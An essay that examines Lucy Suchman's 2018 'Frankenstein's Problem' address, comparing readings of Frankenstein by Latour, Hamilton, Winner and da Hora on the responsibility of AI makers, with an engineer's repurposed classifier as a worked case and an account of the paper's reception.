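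Suchman's argument depends only on the weaker claim that makers have limited control. But if control comes in degrees, duties presumably do too, and she doesn't explain how to divide them. She writes of "us" and "our participation", which could cover a Google engineer, a Pentagon official and the academics in her audience. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls AI supply chains a "nobody's fault" environment, where each participant can plausibly blame another. Telling every participant they are implicated may not help much, since each can agree and still wait for somebody else to act.

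*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes assigning responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. An engineer often knows the most about a system's weaknesses but may have no say in who buys it. She can record those weaknesses, warn people and refuse some work. Her company chooses its customers and writes the contracts, so it owes more than she does. A state can make rules for every company, and when its own armed forces are the customer, it also decides how they use the system.

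How much the engineer can change depends on the others doing their share. Winner doubted that teaching ethics to engineers would achieve much if they then went to work in organisations that mock "the very idea of responsible conduct". An engineer who loses her job for raising a concern has met her obligation, but the system may go ahead unchanged.

Suchman's duty to remain in relation also has no obvious end, and few people could meet it for everything they have worked on. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with questions that include how far and for how long developers should answer for their products.

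### Care, slaves, partners and monsters

Someone who accepts the duty still needs to know what kind of relation to have. Suchman adopts the argument of María Puig de la Bellacasa's *Matters of Care* (2017) that care is ambivalent in both its significance and its nature. Suchman doesn't give an example, but Victor Frankenstein is one. He destroys the unfinished female out of concern for the human species, and so betrays the creature he has already made. Puig de la Bellacasa recommends "committed knowledge as a form of care", which fits Suchman's view that critics of a technology should know it well.

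Suchman thinks two fantasies distort the relation between makers and machines. In one, the machine is autonomous and stands apart from everyone, and in the other, its makers have complete control over it. The figures of the slave and the partner, for which she cites Daniel Cardoso Llach's book on design software, at least put people and machines in a relationship. But slavery is inherently unjust, and how just a partnership is depends on the project it serves.

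It is unclear who suffers the injustice when the slave is a machine. If the machine feels nothing, the complaint must concern people, either those who learn to want a perfect servant or those whom the servant helps to dominate. This reading fits the rest of the paper, including Suchman's use of Rhee on dehumanisation.

The hope that monsters might challenge their makers comes from Jeffrey Jerome Cohen's essay "The Promise of Monsters" (2012). Shelley's creature does this on the glacier, when he tells Victor what a maker owes. Most machines have no such case to make. The hope is more plausible if the monsters are the people whom a system marks as suspicious or alien, since they can object to the standards used to judge them.

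The word "creature" causes another difficulty because it suggests a single thing, like the one body Victor made and could point to. In 2023 Suchman published an article on what she called the uncontroversial "thingness" of AI. She warned against treating AI as a single thing, or even as a thing at all, according to *The Cost of Staying with the Trouble*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science. Companies market some computer systems as AI, but it doesn't follow that a single thing called artificial intelligence exists.

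Comparing AI to Frankenstein's creature can obscure its makers' responsibility, because people may argue over what *it* wants or has done and overlook the companies, contracts and data involved. The comparison is safer for a particular product with identifiable makers, but even then "creature" is only a figure of speech for many parts and many people's work.

### An engineer and her classifier

Suppose an engineer trains software to find people and vehicles in aerial photographs of floods, so that rescuers know where to send boats. Her company licenses it to a contractor, and she later learns from the news that the contractor built it into a system that an army uses to look for targets.

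She can't take back the software or see how the army uses it. Her company may still be able to end the licence or withhold updates, so she first has to find out how much control remains and who has it.

She didn't intend this use and perhaps couldn't have foreseen it, in which case it may be unfair to blame her. But she chose the training photographs and decided how many errors were acceptable. A false alarm that wastes a boat trip in a flood may get someone killed in a war. She probably understands those errors better than anyone who now has the software, so there is still something she can do. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a 2023 article by Widder and Nafus, based on interviews with engineers, described people taking responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. On that narrower view, her responsibility ended when the classifier passed its tests.

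To stay engaged, she could send the contractor a list of known errors, press her company to end the licence, or object in public. She could also resign, as Liguori did at Google DeepMind. If she left quietly and tried to forget about it, she would be doing roughly what Victor did. Leaving could be a form of engagement if she explained why and kept up her opposition, though she would lose whatever access she had.

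Improving the classifier would be an ambivalent form of care. It might stop the army from mistaking some civilians for fighters, but it might also make an unlawful campaign more efficient and easier to defend. She therefore has to judge the campaign as well as the software, as Suchman did with Project Maven.

The contractor may advertise the system as a tireless assistant or as the analyst's teammate, but both descriptions leave out the people in the photographs. The engineer hasn't changed the code, yet the label "person", which meant someone to rescue in the flood, may now mean someone to attack.

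Survivors and relatives might question this if they can find out that the classifier played a part. But they will have little evidence if the system keeps no record of whom it marked and with what confidence. The engineer knows what the classifier can record, and she can press her company to make those records a condition of the licence.

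## Other readings of Frankenstein and the paper's citations

If Victor's fault was abandoning his creature, makers should stay with what they make. Winner drew roughly that lesson in 1977, and Suchman drew it again in 2018. Readers who think Victor's fault was something else ask something different of makers.

### Latour and the abandoned child

The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour published "Love Your Monsters" in the *Breakthrough Journal* six or seven years before Suchman's address. He thought Victor's crime was that he "abandoned the creature to itself", not hubris or high technology. Latour concluded that "we must care for our technologies as we do our children". An essay in *The New Atlantis* quotes both lines and disputes them.

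Latour was arguing with environmentalists. In *The Monsters of Bruno Latour*, the Breakthrough Institute, which publishes the journal, explained his view that technologies will go wrong and cause new problems, as children do, so people have to keep looking after them and improving them. Latour therefore wanted to reform the precautionary principle, which the institute describes as an argument against any innovation that nobody can prove completely safe. Most versions of the principle are much less strict.

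Suchman doesn't cite Latour, and she didn't need him for the point about neglect, which Winner had made more than thirty years before him. Unlike parents, a company can decide that its creation was a bad idea and withdraw it, and sometimes it should. Latour's comparison with children makes this look cruel. Suchman's version is better because it allows people to stay in relation with a technology by opposing it, as the Google employees did with Project Maven.

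Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* contrasted Latour's idea with the behavior of Elon Musk, who had called AI "our greatest existential threat" while working on a way for people to live on Mars. The magazine compared this to Victor running from the room. The comparison is a little unfair, because Musk was warning people in public, while Victor kept his story to himself until after Elizabeth's death.

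The essay in The New Atlantis argues that Latour plays down Victor's pride. On its reading, Victor did two things wrong. First, he built a person for his own glory, which wronged that person from the start, because a child ought to have parents who love him, not a manufacturer who evaluates him. Second, when Victor finally felt revulsion, he directed it at the creature instead of at his own actions. He had seen only material during the months of work, and by the time he needed to act like a father, he could not.

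The essay is about embryo research and reproductive technology, where the makers do produce persons. The objection is weaker for software, since an engineer's vanity doesn't wrong a classifier. But it still raises a problem of timing, because care that begins when the creature opens his eyes comes after the most important decision, which is whether to make him. Suchman says little about that decision, and a duty to "remain in relation" seems to apply only once there is something to relate to. In practice, though, she asked the delegates in Geneva for a prohibition in advance.

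### Hamilton and the monster's master

The Australian ethicist Clive Hamilton, in *Love Your Scapegoats*, answered Latour by rewriting the plot. In his version the real creator is Waldman, the chemistry professor at Ingolstadt, and Victor is an anxious assistant who runs away and has a breakdown. Waldman, unafraid, enjoys the power the creature gives him, sends it out to destroy things, and makes more creatures. Hamilton concludes that people should fear the monster's masters more than the monster. He says environmentalists know that their enemy is Monsanto, not genetically modified food, and Exxon, not oil.

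On this reading, Victor's flight is forgivable. Hamilton credits him with admitting what he had done and trying to make amends, and thinks his only mistake was to hunt the creature instead of taming it. This judgment is generous, since in the novel Victor keeps silent while Justine hangs for a murder he believes his creature committed. But Hamilton's main complaint is that Latour scolds people who recoil from a destructive technology when its owners won't even admit that it does harm. Hamilton calls loving the monster and trying to smuggle a code of ethics into Waldman's laboratory "a weary capitulation". He wants a pause, then a wiser Frankenstein in Waldman's place who would know how to make monsters that people can love.

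Hamilton also objects to Latour's theology. Latour had asked people to show their creations the same patience and commitment that God shows his. Hamilton replies that nobody can be sure God has kept his patience, and that people who trust in rescue will become reckless. Carbon dioxide disrupts the climate for millennia, and later care cannot bring back the dead or an extinct species. This objection also applies to Suchman's idea of continued engagement, at least where it starts after the harm.

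Very little in Shelley's novel supports Hamilton's reading. Waldman encourages and flatters Victor but, according to the essay in The New Atlantis, seems to have little to do with his work, and Victor makes his discovery almost alone. Nobody commissions the creature, pays for it or profits from it, so Hamilton had to invent a master. Companies and armies order most of the technologies that people now compare to the monster, so every use of the story, including Suchman's, calls for care.

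Suchman's statement that relationship is "not sufficient" partly answers Hamilton. She judges a partnership with a machine by the project it serves, so in her view a machine could have attentive makers and still serve an unjust end. She objected to Maven on these grounds. She would probably also object to Hamilton's hope for "a more benevolent master", because she criticizes the figure of the slave in part for keeping mastery in place.

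But where Hamilton would ask who owns the machine, Suchman asks who counts as an outsider. These questions overlap in the drone programme, where operators can kill the same people whom analysts can't read. Elsewhere the questions are separate, since a company might describe its machines with perfect tact and still use them to control a market. Suchman doesn't explain in her six pages how anyone could take power from such an owner, and Maven suggests why an explanation is needed. The employees' engagement changed what Google did for several years, but the Pentagon kept the project and found other suppliers.

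Hamilton doesn't supply the missing account either. He doesn't say how people would replace Waldman, or what would keep the new master benevolent once he had the same powers. But he is right about where to look, and his reading is the most useful corrective to Suchman's.

### Winner on artificial intelligence

In July 2017 Resilience published *Frankenstein*, an essay in which Winner applied "Frankenstein's problem" to AI and robotics. He now stressed that people seek power through science first and recognise what they owe to others later or never, and that the monsters come from this gap. Victor first felt a creator's duties on the glacier, when his brother was already dead. Winner therefore argued that makers should think about a new thing's place among people before they release it, and be willing to stop.

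Winner's example of the wrong order is Robert Oppenheimer, who led the building of the atomic bomb. A few months after Hiroshima, he told the American Philosophical Society that he and his colleagues had made "an evil thing" and had again raised the question of whether science is good for people. He said that as scientists they had to answer with "an unalterable yes". The critic Lewis Mumford responded with an essay in which he called the planners of atomic war madmen and told them to dismantle every bomb.

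Winner observes that a bomb can't argue with its makers as Shelley's creature does, so critics and whistleblowers have to argue instead. He names Edward Snowden, who had worked on the American surveillance system he exposed, and an army chaplain who resigned in 2016 over drone killings. Both fit Suchman's idea of engagement through opposition rather well. Suchman spoke the year after Winner's essay came out, but the only work of his she cites is the 1977 book.

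Winner was harsher about AI. Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others had recently warned that AI might outdo or even end humanity, yet Winner wrote that "vanishingly few" of those raising the alarm suggested a halt or a moratorium, and that their preferred answer was "to fund more A.I. and advanced robotics". He singled out an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, signed by hundreds of computer scientists and others, which recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". He compared it to a call for proposals that Victor might have sent to his friends.

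This criticism is partly unfair, because research on making a system safe isn't the same as research on making it more powerful. But the letter did rest on the assumption that systems would become more capable, which Winner wanted people to question. He also complained that the experts weren't consulting workers, even though one study he cites put about 47 percent of American jobs at high risk from computerisation. He preferred the example of Lord Byron, who told the House of Lords in 1812 that proper meetings between the Luddites and their masters might have restored the peace.

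The charge that nobody in the field proposes stopping is out of date. In an open letter in March 2023, the same institute called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Neither group asked for a permanent halt. Winner's complaint about who gets to take part in the discussion holds up better, since letters like these still come mostly from experts and employees.

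### Da Hora and the method of making

The Brazilian computer scientist Nina da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, thinks critics of AI have focused too much on creations that escape control. She examines Victor's method, in which he takes bodies apart, stitches the pieces into something standardised and treats the result as a legitimate form of life. She argues that facial recognition does the same to a face, and that the method itself is at fault, whatever happens afterwards.

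The system she describes starts with a surveillance image of about two million pixel values. It finds a face, crops it, marks five points on it, and warps it into a standard position, which leaves 12,544 pixels. A neural network turns these into 512 numbers, called an embedding. Engineers train the network to place embeddings close together for pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people. To decide whether two pictures show the same person, the system measures how close their embeddings are and reports a match if the score passes a threshold that someone chose.

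Da Hora casts the embedding as the creature and the institution that runs the system as Victor. The person who suffers is a third party, whose face the system processed. Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police held for thirty hours after a false match, told an officer that the man in the surveillance picture wasn't him. The officer answered, "The computer says it's you," giving the score more weight than Williams's own knowledge of who he was. Da Hora calls this computational epistemicide, adapting a term that the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro uses for denying Black people authority as knowers.

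Da Hora doesn't believe that better accuracy would fix this. She argues that a system that was equally accurate for everyone would still strip faces of their context, standardize them, and let an institution decide who someone is by a numerical cut-off. She therefore wants makers to refuse to build facial recognition and institutions to stop using it. As alternatives, she suggests credentials that people hold themselves and show selectively, communities that vouch for their members, and public services that don't require biometric identification. She answers the objection that facial recognition finds missing children by arguing that such rare cases are used to justify a permanent apparatus that scans whole populations.

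Her evidence doesn't quite match her thesis. Williams's arrest and the other wrongful arrests she lists all resulted from errors, so a reformer could reply that more accurate software and a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone would have prevented them. A case in which a correct match still wrongs someone would support her thesis better, such as police identifying a peaceful protester from a photograph of the crowd. She mentions faces taken from protest crowds but makes little use of them in her argument.

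Suchman's use of the novel is also inconsistent. She says early on that Victor's method is unable to care for what it produces. Later she writes that he fails because, having made the creature in this way, "he refuses to respond to what he has produced". That is close to Latour's reading, and it fits the book better. In the novel a blind old man listens kindly to the creature until the man's family comes home and sees it, which suggests that people could have cared for a being made from corpses. The case against facial recognition doesn't depend on this, because a list of 512 numbers doesn't need care.

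Da Hora and Suchman both think that a narrow technical picture of the human being does harm even when the machine works, and neither would accept a more accurate version of the system she criticises. They differ over what should be done. Suchman asks makers to remain involved but leaves open whether they should improve a system or fight it. Da Hora's answer is more definite and easier to check, because a police force either uses facial recognition or doesn't.

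### The reception of Suchman's paper

Da Hora doesn't mention Suchman. Da Hora's 43 references include Shelley's novel and Eileen Hunt Botting's *Artificial Life After Frankenstein* (2020), but not "Frankenstein's Problem" or anything else from the 2018 conference volume. That is a pity, because Suchman's reading is one of those that go beyond the cautionary tale da Hora was trying to replace.

One paper that does cite Suchman's address appeared in 2020 at CHI, a human–computer interaction conference, and concerns designers who think of machine learning as a monster. It argues that monsters have historically been ambiguous and that designers can use the metaphor to ask better questions, which it illustrates with a workshop on machine learning for students' mental health. Its bibliography lists more than 170 works, including Suchman's address, Latour's essay, Winner's book and three other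 papers from the 2018 volume. The paper is about how the metaphor can help designers rather than about the responsibilities of makers.

The available figures don't suggest that Suchman's paper has been widely read. By May 2024 Altmetric, a service that tracks online attention to research, had found three X users who had shared it and six people who had saved it in Mendeley, a reference manager. By February 2026 the conference organisers' digital library had recorded 216 views and 242 downloads. These figures don't include citations, and people may well have read the paper on the publisher's site, where it is free. Its inclusion in one long bibliography is also weak evidence of influence.

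The conference volume contains no reply to her either. Its last chapter, *Frankenstein's Monster as Mythical Mattering* (Hardwicke, 2018), is also about creators and their creations, but the volume came out in the same month as the conference, so Hardwicke had presumably finished before Suchman spoke. Hardwicke treats a certain way of pursuing knowledge as the real monster, and draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan to ask what would have to matter to people before they could "love" their technologies. The word "love" recalls Latour, although he rejected Heidegger's assumptions about technology. Like the essay in The New Atlantis, Hardwicke's chapter places the start of the trouble before Victor's flight, in the kind of knowledge he was after.

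In *Caring for the Monstrous Algorithm*, Lee, Landström and Palmås (2024) argue that analysts should look at an algorithm both as a technical object and as part of a web of relations. They use the handling of the Covid-19 pandemic to show what decision-makers miss when they look only at the object. This resembles Suchman's warning against treating AI as a single thing. They need not have taken the link between monsters and care from her 2018 address, because Latour and the conference organisers had both made it before she did. Lee and colleagues ask for care from social scientists who study algorithms, whereas Suchman asks for it from everyone who takes part in making them.
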